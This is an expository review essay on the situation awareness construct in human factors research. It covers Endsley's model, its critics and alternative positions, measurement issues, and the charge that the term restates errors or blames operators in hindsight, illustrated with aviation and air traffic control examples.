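In *Situation Awareness* (2015), a commentary on Endsley's article, Christopher Wickens, one of the construct's three defenders in 2008, strongly endorsed its usefulness in applications and agreed with Endsley about the fallacies. He also discussed the difference between awareness and choice or action, the difference between long-term and working memory, and the importance and difficulty of Level 3.

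He connected the point about memory to how fast things change. A pilot can learn the height of the hills around an airport once and keep it in long-term memory for years, but he has to keep updating his knowledge of another aircraft's position. A single score that averages answers about both could therefore hide a difference between two kinds of knowledge that fail for different reasons. A defender of the construct has to either assume that the difference is small or report the scores separately.

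Projection is harder to score than perception because the operator's job is often to prevent the predicted event. Suppose a controller expects two aircraft to come too close and turns one of them away. The conflict never occurs because he acted, but a careless scorer would mark his prediction wrong. Testers can avoid this by asking what will happen if nobody acts, though an observer then has to supply the correct answer.

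Uncertainty also makes a controller's understanding hard to score. If each of ten situations has a 30 percent chance of a conflict, a controller who knows this exactly should answer no each time she is asked whether there will be one. On average she will be wrong three times, although nobody could have understood the situations better. A less able colleague who guesses might beat her on a short test. Asking for probabilities would be fairer, but it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and one halt allows only a few.

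Projection is still important, because a controller who knows only where aircraft are now will find out about conflicts too late. It is the level of situation awareness with the most obvious value in preventing accidents, but a wrong answer at this level is weaker evidence of poor awareness than a wrong answer at the others.

### Finding where a design fails

Defenders' best practical argument is that designers can see from a performance score that something went wrong, but an awareness score can help them find out where. For example, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, and SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, listed the crash in slides from 2000 as a possible case of confusion about an autopilot's mode. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they intended an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, that angle would have produced a descent of about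 800 feet a minute, about a quarter of the rate they may have set.

Suppose that testers reproduce this in a simulator and several crews descend too fast, all with the same performance record. The testers halt the simulation and ask which mode the autopilot is in, whether the rate of descent is normal for this approach, and how high the aircraft will be in one minute. Crews who get the mode wrong may need a clearer indicator. If they know the mode and the rate but don't realize that the rate is abnormal, showing the planned path beside the actual one might help. Crews who understand all that but misjudge their future height might benefit from a display that projects the path forward. A wrong answer is only a starting point, but it is a better one than a count of bad approaches.

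The standard experimental example is Endsley and Esin Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have left a task to a machine are often slow or clumsy when it fails and they have to take over. Endsley and Kiris gave participants a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. They compared five ways of dividing the work between the person and the program.

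| Condition | What the person did | What the expert system did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Decided and acted | Nothing |
| Decision support | Decided and acted | Made recommendations |
| Consensual | Agreed or refused | Decided, and acted if the person agreed |
| Monitored | Could veto | Decided, and acted unless the person objected |
| Full automation | Watched | Decided and acted |

The expert system then failed and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. A designer who had only the decision times would know that full automation had slowed people's decisions after the failure, but not why. People might have stopped watching, lost practice at the task, or watched without thinking about what they saw.

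Participants' answers to awareness questions helped to narrow this down. Under full automation, their knowledge of the basic facts (Level 1 awareness) was no worse than in the manual condition, but they had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the task (Level 2). If they had stopped watching, their knowledge of the facts should have suffered too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. How much awareness people lost also depended heavily on how much control they kept. This suggests leaving people part of the decision, rather than treating the problem as inattention and giving them brighter displays and louder alarms, which won't do much for people who have already seen the information.

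It is a good demonstration of how a score can separate explanations, but it doesn't establish that poor awareness caused the delay. Full automation could have lowered comprehension and separately slowed decisions, for example by leaving people out of practice at making them. To test this, researchers could keep the automation the same and improve only the participants' understanding, perhaps with a short briefing just before the failure. The briefing should speed up decisions if poor awareness caused the delay, but make little difference if lack of practice did.

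In a later experiment with thirty people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned these functions to people or computers in different combinations. Participants had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer selected the option, though overall performance improved only slightly. Having the computer carry out the option improved performance during normal operation, but people recovered less well after a failure.

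So taking a decision away from people doesn't always make them less aware. In this task, it may have freed their attention to follow what was going on. The result is some evidence against the suspicion that awareness scores merely confirm what Endsley expects, since a simple reading of the 1995 study would have predicted the opposite. But the change that improved awareness was not the one that most affected recovery, so a design team that chose its automation by awareness scores alone could have missed the trouble people had when they had to take over.

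### When awareness and performance come apart

Defenders don't want awareness scores to match performance perfectly, because designers would then learn nothing from the scores that they couldn't learn from performance, and a critic could fairly say that researchers were measuring the same thing twice. Wickens's distinction between awareness and choice explains part of the mismatch. A pilot may know exactly where a thunderstorm is and still fly into it because he is anxious to get home. Luck explains some of the rest. A pilot who misreads his altitude by a thousand feet may come to no harm because there is no other traffic.

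These explanations cover every possible case, so no single run could count against the construct. An aware operator who does well confirms the theory, and so does an unaware one who does badly. An aware operator who does badly is said to have made a poor choice, and an unaware one who does well is said to have been lucky.

Researchers could test the claim that awareness helps performance by observing many runs. Suppose they observe 200, and the operator has good awareness in half of them, by a standard fixed beforehand. Operators perform well in 80 of the 100 runs with good awareness and in 60 of the 100 without it. There are then 80 exceptions, made up of 20 failures with good awareness and 60 successes without it. Yet the difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of only about 6 if the runs are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If operators had performed well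 in 70 runs of each kind, the claim would have failed this test, even though researchers could still have explained away any individual run.

The claim that awareness makes good performance more likely can therefore still be refuted as a statement about probabilities. But it is weak unless someone specifies how much more likely. With enough runs, researchers could detect a difference of one percentage point, which would be consistent with the claim but of no use to a designer.

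Defenders can also change what they say the theory predicts after seeing the results. Endsley and Sasangohar dismissed an unfavourable meta-analysis by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues partly because it did not account for how different aspects of awareness relate to different aspects of performance. That could be a sound objection. Knowing the fuel level should help a pilot decide when to divert but needn't help him land smoothly, so pooling the two would hide a real effect. But there are many possible pairings of awareness and performance, and some will correlate by chance. The objection is convincing only if defenders use the theory to specify the right pairings before anyone looks at the correlations.

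Something similar happened when Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning failed to find the usual drawbacks of high automation in a realistic setting. Researchers who defend the existence of those drawbacks replied that the study had assessed awareness inappropriately and might have been too small to detect an effect. Both are ordinary reasons to distrust a negative result, and the right response is a larger study with a measure that both sides accept in advance.

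Researchers can also check the excuses for individual cases. If an aware operator fails because of a bad choice, she should make much the same choice when given all the relevant facts and plenty of time to consider them. If she then chooses well, the original test probably missed something she didn't know. Researchers can check for luck by repeating the task. If an unaware operator has a 60 percent chance of getting through any one run without trouble, his chance of getting through ten independent runs is about 0.6 percent. An operator who keeps failing the questions but succeeding at the task is much more likely to know something the questions don't cover than to be lucky.

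## Positions between rejection and acceptance

### A label for several processes

An operator may know something important that none of the questions cover, and Nadine Sarter and David Woods doubted that anyone could draw up the right list in advance. In *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* (1995), they called it futile to look for the most important contents of situation awareness, because the meaning of any piece of data depends on its context. For example, a pilot learns little from the fuel gauge just after taking off with full tanks, but it may be his most important instrument after he has circled above a closed airport for an hour.

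Sarter and Woods had been more hopeful in *Situation awareness: A critical but ill-defined phenomenon* (1991). They asked researchers to test how quickly pilots could retrieve and combine what they knew, by staging complex, changing situations and finding less intrusive ways to question pilots in flight. They also complained that people used the term "situation awareness" intuitively, without agreeing on what it meant. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, repeated the complaint in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, which Gilson, Garland and Koonce edited in 1994. He had found it defined as a kind of knowledge, as a skill and even as a sixth sense.

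By 1995 Sarter and Woods regarded "situation awareness" as just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities. John Flach took a similar position that year, proposing to keep the term as a description but not as a cause.

Their research on cockpit automation is the best argument for this position. An autopilot with many modes gives pilots more ways to do a task, but they have to know how each mode behaves, choose the right one, and keep track of which one is active and what it is doing. In a mix-up like the one suspected at Strasbourg, a pilot may not know how the modes differ, may forget to check which one is active, or may check and then miss a change that the automation makes a minute later. Training would help only if the pilot didn't know the modes, and an alert would help only if he missed the change. A designer who can tell these problems apart doesn't need an overall score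 for awareness.

The problem with using "situation awareness" as a label is that nobody has to say what it excludes. Carsten and Vanderhaegen wondered how a concept could be useful if nobody can understand or define it precisely. Endsley could add that some of the processes grouped under the label, such as checking an indicator, are situation assessment rather than situation awareness.

The point about context also proves less than Sarter and Woods suggest. Testers can write questions for a particular scenario, for example by asking about fuel in the holding pattern but not after take-off. But they can't assume that a score of 70 percent in one scenario reflects the same amount of awareness as 70 percent in the other.

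### A score that need not represent anything

Joost de Winter proposed in 2014 that constructs such as workload and situation awareness are mostly operational, a term he took from the statistician David Hand. Hand contrasts operational measurement with representational measurement, in which relations between the numbers match relations between the things measured. For example, two 40-centimetre sticks laid end to end reach as far as one 80-centimetre stick, so adding the numbers matches joining the sticks. Freeze-probe scores don't add in this way, because two controllers who each score 40 percent do not amount to one who scores 80. Nor has anybody shown that going from 40 to 50 takes the same gain in knowledge as going from 80 to 90.

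Situation awareness can be treated as an operational measure, a quantity defined by the procedure used to measure it. Such a measure is worth having if it predicts something useful, such as which controllers will miss a conflict. This position is similar to treating situation awareness as an intervening variable, but it concedes more, because an operational measure doesn't need the additive structure that an intervening variable can have. Electrical resistance, for example, is an intervening variable, and the resistances of two wires joined end to end add up, just as the lengths of sticks do.

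Psychologists had this argument long before human factors researchers did. In the 1930s the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether anyone could measure sensations. The physicist Norman Campbell, an influential member, held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add one sensation to another. Stanley Smith Stevens, whose scale of loudness was the committee's main target, replied in 1946 that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules. He later showed that when people assigned numbers to how bright or loud something seemed, their answers followed a power law, with a characteristic exponent for each sense. For brightness the exponent is about one third, so a light must be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright.

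De Winter's position has an advantage over Endsley's, because the objection that awareness cannot mirror the world does not apply to a score that nobody claims mirrors it. But he admitted that human factors had nothing with the predictive power of Stevens' law. He also tracked mentions of 22 workload questionnaires and found that the NASA Task Load Index had come to dominate the field while many others soon faded. Critics had been pointing out the same faults in the index since 1986, and nobody had corrected them. De Winter concluded that researchers used it mainly because other researchers did. If constructs should be judged by how well they predict, this is a bad sign, since it suggests that researchers were not choosing their measures on that basis.

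Letting the procedure define the quantity also creates a problem, because a freeze probe, a real-time probe and a self-rating would then define three different quantities. Low correlations between them would not count against any of them, but there would be little reason to call all three "situation awareness", and a success for one would not support the others. Prediction alone also doesn't tell a designer what to change. Drilling controllers on the probe questions would raise their scores, but knowing whether they would also spot more conflicts requires a theory of what the scores represent. Dekker's more practical answer is that courts treat the construct as real, whatever researchers mean by it.

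De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, accepted the operational view but refused to equate a construct with one scale. They compared workload to IQ, which is what IQ tests measure and is useful even though it is not intelligence itself. On their account, workload is the proportion of an operator's capacity that a task uses. After a sleepless night, an operator may keep performance steady by trying harder, but this leaves less capacity for anything unexpected. They therefore recommended measuring performance, self-reports and, if possible, physiology. They added that these measures need not correlate, because if they did, one of them would be enough.

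Expecting measures to disagree is reasonable for a tired operator, since the theory predicts which measure should change and which should not. As a general rule it is too permissive, because if researchers never expect measures to agree, disagreement can't count against the construct. Anyone who applies the rule to situation awareness should therefore say beforehand where the measures will diverge. They might predict, for example, that overconfident novices will rate their own awareness highly but do badly on a freeze probe.

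The operational view may best describe constructs at an early stage. De Winter placed constructs on a continuum and thought that links to brain activity might move them towards the representational end. Matthews and colleagues later suggested that workload ratings describe how operators perceive themselves and are only loosely connected to how they process the task. They thought that modern test validation, including statistical models of the common factors behind people's answers, could lead to more representational measures.

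### A property of systems

Stanton and colleagues note that people have located situation awareness in operators' heads, in displays and other objects, and in the interaction between people and their environment. Their own theory of distributed situation awareness, which they published in 2006 and were still defending in 2010, puts it in the interaction. In this theory, a system's awareness is the knowledge it uses for a task, held partly by people and partly by devices, which pass it on in "transactions". Team members' knowledge has to be compatible but not identical. When a controller clears an aircraft to descend, the pilot who is flying may think about how to fly the descent while the other pilot thinks about what to check.

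To study this, researchers observe people at work without interrupting them, draw a network of the concepts involved, and work out who had access to what knowledge at each point.

In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton (2015) agreed with almost all of Dekker's criticism of situation awareness as something individuals have, and concluded that systems lose awareness, not people. Their example is a June 2007 collision near Kerang, in Victoria, Australia, where a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing. The crash killed 11 passengers and injured 15 other people, including the truck driver. The official investigation ruled out the train, the truck, the road and rail infrastructure and the warning devices as causes, and reported that the driver had not responded in time "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged the driver, and a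 jury acquitted him.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton looked in the same report for failures elsewhere in the system. People had not passed on information about earlier near misses at the crossing. The risk assessment tool had not raised enough concern to get boom barriers installed soon, and budgets were limited. Physical features of the site hid the approaching train. The driver had taken this route once a week for seven years without meeting a train, and when he checked the warning lights he did not perceive them as flashing. This is the systems view at its best, because it identifies several things to fix rather than only the driver's loss of situation awareness.

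They dismissed the boom gates, LED lights, rumble strips and active warning signs later installed at the crossing as an attempt to fix a broken driver. This is puzzling, because their own list of the system's failures included the delay in installing boom barriers.

Endsley's objection about flight strips, that displays and documents are not aware of anything, applies here too. She regarded them as sources of awareness and thought they could be aware only if they were independent decision makers. She also warned that if awareness can be anywhere in a system, people will think it is enough for the information to be somewhere in it. In Dekker's imagined court case, an old record of the patient's drug reaction might have been in an archive in another state, where it did not help her.

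Salmon, Walker and Stanton can answer the warning about archives because they require the information to reach someone. In their version of the cross-examination, the doctor replies that the system held the information but did not get it to him, and the lawyer then calls fourteen more witnesses.

Studying transactions still requires claims about individual minds, although proponents of distributed situation awareness say it lets researchers avoid having to see inside people's heads. At Kerang, the investigators found no fault with the warning lights that could explain the crash, so whether the transaction between the lights and the driver succeeded depends on what the driver perceived.

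Stanton and colleagues' description of the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows the same difficulty. They write that the aeroplane and its cockpit systems were not aware of the airspeed, and that the crew were then unaware of why the autopilot had disconnected. The first claim could be reworded, without losing any meaning, to say that the aeroplane had no valid speed reading. The claim about the crew is harder to reword this way, because pilots can have a reading in front of them and not understand it.

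Moving awareness to the system doesn't remove the circularity that Dekker complained of, either. Salmon, Walker and Stanton say that the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole and not to its parts, and that it is emergent because it can't be reduced to individual cognition. All of this would be equally true on a day when the truck stopped, so it can't explain why the truck failed to stop, though the unreported near misses and the hidden train might.

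The systems view mostly replaces the construct of situation awareness rather than supporting its validity. Studies that question individual operators neither support nor refute the systems view, and a map of who had which information would be just as useful without the label "awareness". Distributed awareness could become a valid construct in its own right if researchers scored the compatibility of a team's knowledge before the outcome and the scores predicted success. As partial evidence, Stanton and colleagues cite studies in which distributed awareness correlated with success or failure at a task.

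Their review is more conciliatory than the 2015 commentary. They recommend individual models for stable tasks with accepted rules, such as a pilot's pre-flight checks, and systems models for less predictable work spread across many people and machines. This is sensible advice about methods, but it still leaves "situation awareness" referring to two different things.

### Repair instead of disposal

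In *Situation Awareness: Is the glass half empty or half full?*, Patrick Millot (2015) wanted to keep the construct but fix it. He began with a dilemma for designers. People make errors, but they also detect and correct their own errors and the machine's malfunctions, so a designer who removes people to prevent errors also loses their corrections. Situation awareness is useful here because people can only correct what they have noticed.

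Millot admitted that situation awareness has too many competing definitions, although he thought Endsley's was clear, and that some definitions come with no way to measure what they define. He also found that accounts of a team's collective awareness lack a basis in how teams are organized, so designers have no method for supporting it. He proposed one based on research on cooperation between people and machines, using what he called a common workspace.

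Two controllers may be responsible for the same airspace, one planning the traffic and the other talking to the pilots. A common workspace might show both of them which conflicts each has identified and what each intends to do. If the planner has marked a conflict between two aircraft and his colleague has not, both can see this while there is still time to act. Endsley's objection to distributed awareness doesn't apply, because the workspace only helps if somebody reads it.

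This is the most practical of the four positions, but its supporters assume that the construct is worth repairing. A workspace could help a team merely by making the controllers check each other's work, and its success would then be little evidence for situation awareness. Researchers could test this by measuring both controllers' knowledge with and without the workspace and checking whether the teams whose knowledge improved most also handled traffic better. Without such a test, a defender of the construct could keep repairing it indefinitely.

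### The positions compared

Few of these researchers have said what evidence would change their minds, so the last column lists the evidence that should, judging by their own arguments.

| Position | What the term refers to | Can it be a cause? | What should change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekker and Hollnagel: folk model | Nothing more specific than the failure it is meant to explain | No | Awareness scores that predict errors better than direct records of performance do |
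| Endsley: knowledge | What an operator perceives, comprehends and projects | Yes, of decisions | Operators who repeatedly decide no better when they know more |
| Parasuraman and colleagues: diagnosis | An operator's continuous diagnosis of a changing situation | Yes, by making good performance more likely | Repeated failure of predictions that researchers stated beforehand |
| Sarter and Woods: label | A variety of cognitive processes | Only the separate processes can | A single score that predicts more than measures of the separate processes |
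| De Winter: operational quantity | The result of a measuring procedure | It doesn't need to be | Scores that predict nothing useful, or strong evidence that they represent something in the operator |
| Salmon, Walker and Stanton: system property | Knowledge spread across people and devices | Yes, when the system loses it, but not when one person does | Individual scores that explain accidents as well as an analysis of the whole system does |
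| Millot: repairable construct | Individual awareness, plus a team's collective awareness | Yes, through what people notice and correct | Common workspaces that improve neither a team's knowledge nor its work |

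## Whether losing situation awareness explains an error or restates it

The sharpest disagreement among these positions is over whether situation awareness can cause anything. John Flach, a psychologist at Wright State University who wanted to keep the term only as a description, made the argument against treating it as a cause that later critics have repeated. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), he used the psychologist Benton Underwood's distinction between concepts that describe a phenomenon and concepts that name its cause. He warned that researchers who treat situation awareness as an object inside the operator may end up presenting it as "the cause of itself".

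### Flach's argument

Applied to a single error, the argument has five steps.

1. A pilot fails to respond appropriately to a threat.
2. An investigator concludes from this failure alone that the pilot had lost situation awareness.
3. She then gives the loss of situation awareness as the reason he failed to respond.
4. But by "lost situation awareness" she meant only that he had not responded as the situation required.
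5. So she has explained the failure by the failure.

The fourth step is easy to overlook, but the argument doesn't work without it, because people often infer causes from effects. For example, a woman who sees footprints in fresh snow concludes that somebody has walked past, and that this explains the footprints. Her only evidence for the explanation is the footprints themselves. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and did not think they had to be circular. Somebody walking past is a separate event from the footprints, and there could be other evidence for it, such as a neighbour who saw the person.

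Whether losing situation awareness explains an error therefore depends largely on what the investigator means by it. An investigator who writes that "the crew lost situation awareness" may mean only that they flew badly. The claim that "the crew did not know that the aircraft had turned left" is more specific and could be false, since they might have noticed the turn but been wrong about where the mountains were.

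Flach restated the argument at a November 1995 conference, whose proceedings are Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. When researchers treat situation awareness as an explanation rather than a description, he said, it becomes both what they measure and the cause of the differences they find. He described scientists who make this mistake as having lost situation awareness, which, taken literally, is the kind of explanation he was warning against.

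He compared situation awareness used in this way to caloric, a substance that scientists once thought flowed from hot objects to cold ones. This is a weaker criticism than he intended, because although caloric did not exist, the theory of it was not circular. The theory suggested that an object should eventually run out of heat, but in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon kept producing heat for as long as the boring went on. A theory about something in the operator's head could likewise be wrong without being circular.

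Flach also pointed out that the calorie is still an important measure, although scientists have abandoned the idea of caloric. He thought that situation awareness, as a description, draws attention to how closely perception, decision and action depend on each other and on the environment, and encourages research into how a system's design affects performance. On his view, a researcher could report that pilots with a new display keep better track of other traffic, but she should explain the improvement by how the pilots and the display work together, rather than by saying the pilots had more awareness.

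In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker attributes a different circular argument to Flach. In this argument, complacency explains why an operator lost situation awareness, and the loss of situation awareness is the evidence that he was complacent. Flach's conference paper describes a pilot who fails to respond to a threat, and its account of the circle does not mention complacency.

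In Flach's circle, the loss of awareness is supposed to explain the error, whereas in Dekker's, complacency is supposed to explain the loss of awareness. A perfect test of awareness would break Flach's circle but not Dekker's, because there would still be no separate evidence of complacency, a gap Moray and Inagaki had already pointed out. Dekker's dialogue is therefore a better argument against complacency than against situation awareness.

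Charles Billings, a researcher at Ohio State University, defined situation awareness as an abstraction and concluded in his commentary that it "doesn't 'cause' anything". He was replying to speakers at the 1995 conference who had called deficient situation awareness a causal factor in many airline accidents. He was willing to consider faulty spatial perception, diverted attention, too little time to acquire data, or poor decision-making as causes.

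If Billings's objection is that abstractions can't cause anything, it also rules out most of his own list, since "poor decision-making" is an abstraction too. An abstract term can still refer to something that causes behavior, as "hunger" does. His better argument was that situation awareness lumps many things together in a "black box", and saying only that the box is faulty isn't informative. A designer learns more from "diverted attention" than from "lost situation awareness", though less than from "both pilots were reprogramming the flight computer". Billings also said that nobody can measure an abstraction, but he accepted that investigators can evaluate what an operator is aware of in the relevant parts of a situation, and Endsley claims to measure little more than that.

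### Opium and immunity

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep, and they applaud. His answer implies that the opium caused the sleep, rather than something else such as the late hour, but anyone who already knew that opium puts people to sleep learns nothing from it.

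Immunity is also a power that people name by its effects. Suppose a nurse looks after a patient with measles and doesn't catch it, and a colleague says this is because she is immune. If his only evidence is that she stayed healthy, his explanation is little better than that of Molière's candidate, since she may have been lucky. But a doctor could have tested her blood for antibodies before she met the patient, and might have found none. The result would also help predict whether she will catch measles the next time she is exposed, and whether she is safer than a nurse without antibodies on the same ward.

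An explanation can name a cause without giving its mechanism. In 1796 Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. Jenner could reasonably say that cowpox had protected him, although nobody would discover antibodies for about another century. But the explanation does need evidence of the cause that is separate from the effect and could have gone the other way. Whether "he lost situation awareness" meets this requirement depends on whether the speaker has such evidence or only inferred the loss from the error.

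### A score taken before the error

Defenders of situation awareness reply to Flach that probes measure it independently of the outcome. An invented example shows what that adds.

Eighty air traffic controllers each handle the same simulation, in which two aircraft, C and D, will come too close unless the controller acts. Four minutes before they would, the experimenter pauses the simulation and asks whether D is climbing, which it is. The simulation resumes, and 24 of the controllers, including one named Kemp, fail to separate the aircraft in time.

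An investigator who sees only a recording of the last two minutes might write that Kemp lost situation awareness. She would have to write the same about the other 23, and her only evidence would be the conflict they missed.

A second investigator has the answers from the halt.

| Answer about aircraft D | Missed the conflict | Resolved it | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 | 12 | 60% |
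| Right | 6 | 44 | 12% |

Kemp answered wrongly, so the second investigator can say that he did not know D was climbing, and that controllers who did not know this missed the conflict five times as often as those who did. The difference of 48 percentage points has a standard error of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Her account could also have been shown to be false. If Kemp had answered correctly and still missed the conflict, as six controllers did, she would have had to look for another reason, but the first investigator's verdict would have stayed the same.

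The second investigator also needs the controllers who did not make the error. Of the 24 who missed the conflict, 18 (75 percent) had answered wrongly, but this is evidence that ignorance was to blame only if the rate was lower among the 56 who succeeded. If 42 of those 56 had also answered wrongly, the rate would have been the same in both groups, and knowing about D would have had nothing to do with success. Only 12 of them (21 percent) had answered wrongly.

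Some laboratory measures are less independent than this. In the same proceedings, Richard Pew described an experiment on cockpit displays in which a second aircraft seemed to be landing on a parallel runway, then turned towards the pilot. The researchers measured the pilot's awareness of the traffic by how long he took to start avoiding the other aircraft. Pew accepted such measures only where experts would agree that the response depended largely on awareness.

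Pilots responded differently depending on their display, which is good evidence about the displays. But a researcher who said that some pilots reacted slowly because they had less awareness would be making the circular argument Flach described, since the slow reactions were the only evidence of lower awareness. Billings noticed that many of the studies at the conference inferred awareness from outcomes, and he thought this was dangerous.

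### Tired controllers

Kemp's wrong answer came before his error, but that doesn't show that it contributed to the error. Suppose that half of the 80 controllers had hardly slept. All 40 rested controllers knew that D was climbing and resolved the conflict. Of the 40 tired controllers, 30 didn't know that D was climbing, and 18 of those missed the conflict. The other 10 knew, and six of them missed it. So the tired controllers missed the conflict at the same rate, 60 percent, whether or not they knew about D.

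These figures add up to the same table. Tiredness made controllers both answer wrongly and miss the conflict, and their ignorance of D did not itself cause any misses. Real groups never divide this neatly, but low skill or boredom could have a similar, smaller effect. A researcher who had recorded everyone's hours of sleep could have discovered the problem by comparing tired controllers with each other, but she can't do that for a common cause she hasn't thought of.

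As with the slow decisions in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the remedy is to change what people know and as little else as possible. The experimenter could choose half of the controllers at random and tell them shortly before the conflict that D is climbing. The others should hear an equally long message about uninvolved aircraft, because any message might rouse a tired controller. The message about D should also mention several other aircraft, so that it doesn't reveal which one to worry about. A better display would be a weaker test, because it might make the whole task easier.

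If tiredness was the only cause, about 30 percent of each group should miss the conflict, but if ignorance of D was the cause, only about 12 percent of the informed group should miss it. With 40 controllers in each group, this 18-point difference would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the experimenter would be wise to recruit more controllers. Causation is harder to show than correlation here partly because many of the controllers she informs would have known about D anyway.

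If the experiment succeeds, Billings could accept the result, since "he did not know that D was climbing" is more specific than any of the causes on his list. Endsley could accept it too, because her definition of situation awareness includes knowing about D. They might still disagree about whether a total score explains anything that the answers to the relevant questions don't. To settle this, researchers would need to test whether, among controllers who know the same facts about the aircraft in conflict, those with higher total scores make fewer errors. If they don't, "situation awareness" is a name for a group of causes of error, not an additional cause.

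### What incident reports can show

Researchers can't halt a real incident to ask questions, so they read reports of it afterwards and classify what went wrong. Debra Jones and Endsley did this in *Sources of situation awareness errors in aviation* (1996). They assigned 76 percent of the awareness errors they identified to perception and about 20 percent to comprehension, leaving a few percent for projection.

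Endsley's taxonomy divides each level into types of error, so their method does more than repeat that the crew lost situation awareness. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, a later study of hospital incident reports, lists five types under perception: data that were not available, data that were hard to detect, failure to monitor, misperception and memory loss. These are different claims, and investigators can check some of them without relying on the error, for example by examining the equipment to find out whether it displayed the data.

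The types that concern the operator's mind are harder to check. If a report says only that a pilot descended below his assigned altitude without realizing it, a coder who picks "failure to monitor" over "misperception" or "memory loss" is guessing. She needs more evidence, such as the pilot's own account of what he was looking at.

Counting unavailable data as an awareness error is also odd. Pew and Billings distinguished three kinds of awareness: the ideal, what someone could attain with the available information, and what an operator actually has. Pew wanted researchers to define the first two without reference to how the crew performed. A pilot whose instruments never showed a fault may have known everything he could have known. Billings regarded a gap between ideal and attainable awareness as a design problem, and recording it under the same heading as a pilot's failure to look seems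 misleading.

The 76 percent is also a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how likely perception is to fail. Suppose crews have to take in 10,000 items of information and make 100 predictions, and they get 76 of the items and 4 of the predictions wrong. Perception accounts for far more errors, but it fails less than 1 percent of the time, while prediction fails 4 percent of the time. A designer who concentrated on perception because of its larger share of errors might neglect prediction, which crews do worse. The incidents alone don't show how often crews missed similar information on flights where nothing happened, so the figure has the same weakness as the 75 percent in Kemp's experiment before anybody counted the successful controllers.

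Jentsch, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *Who is flying this plane anyway?*, analysed over 300 civilian incident reports from the American Aviation Safety Reporting System. They concluded that loss of situation awareness was responsible for an incident more often when the captain was flying than when the first officer was, and found that the pilot flying was more likely to lose situation awareness than the other pilot. Dekker cites the study as proof that researchers kept treating situation awareness as a cause despite Flach's warning.

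He is right to object to "responsible for", but the comparison between captains and first officers isn't circular. Coders don't have to use the error to infer who was flying, and the results could have shown first officers doing worse. Here the researchers are trying to explain the loss of awareness, which is close to the descriptive use that Flach allowed.

Jentsch and colleagues also report that the person flying seems to commit more of the critical errors that lead to an incident. If coders inferred both the loss of awareness and the error from the same few sentences of a report, the results for awareness and for errors may be one finding reported twice. The person flying also has more opportunities to make such errors.

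In the incidents, captains lost situation awareness more often than first officers when flying. This held across aircraft types, stages of flight and weather conditions, which counts against the idea that captains just take over when the weather is bad. But captains may not lose track of the situation more often than first officers do. A first officer may be reluctant to correct a captain, while a captain has no such difficulty with a first officer. Captains' lapses would then turn into incidents more often without being more common. Airlines could use the finding in training either way, but they would need to know whether to teach captains to fly differently or first officers to speak up.

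Coding of this kind is not circular if it only describes what incident reports contain. As an explanation of the incidents, it is circular unless coders have some evidence of what the pilot knew besides the error itself. Coders could reduce the circularity by splitting into two groups, one that reads each report only up to the moment before the error and judges what the pilot knew, and another that classifies the error. Researchers would also have to apply the same procedure to uneventful flights, which incident reports do not cover.

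Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed 20 controllers re-creations of real air traffic control errors and questioned them about the traffic as they watched. The answers measured awareness separately from the original error, and they can show which facts are hard to keep track of in such traffic. But the controllers couldn't change how each re-creation ended, so their answers can't show that knowing more would have prevented the error. To link those facts to errors, researchers would need to add re-creations of equally busy traffic that ended safely, since heavy traffic could lower the controllers' scores and independently cause errors.

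## Whether the term blames operators with the benefit of hindsight

Dekker's moral objection to situation awareness starts from the fact that anyone who classifies an incident report knows how the incident ended, while the crew at the time did not. In 2013 he argued that researchers had made awareness look scientific by treating the mind as a mirror of the world, and that researchers, investigators, the media and the courts now blamed people for losing it. He returned to the point in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, calling an operator's loss of awareness "merely the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now".

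### From a gap in knowledge to a breach of duty

After an accident, an investigator can always find some fact that the operator didn't know and call the gap a loss of situation awareness. Researchers have written that accurate awareness is integral to good performance, so the gap looks like a professional failing. A court may then treat it as a breach of the duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other people.

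An operator can fail to know something without failing in a duty. Courts generally judge negligence by what a reasonable person in the operator's position would have done, and reasonable people don't know everything either. Dekker complains that the vocabulary hides the step from not knowing to being at fault. The word "lost" makes this worse because it suggests that the operator once had the knowledge and was careless with it.

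Dekker gives two legal examples. In one, prosecutors accused an operator of criminal negligence over an accident that killed two people, saying the operator had "lost situation awareness". In a 2016 editorial for the aviation safety magazine HindSight, he added that the case was Canadian, but he didn't name the defendant or report the outcome. The example shows that a prosecutor thought the phrase would help, but it doesn't show whether the phrase persuaded a court.

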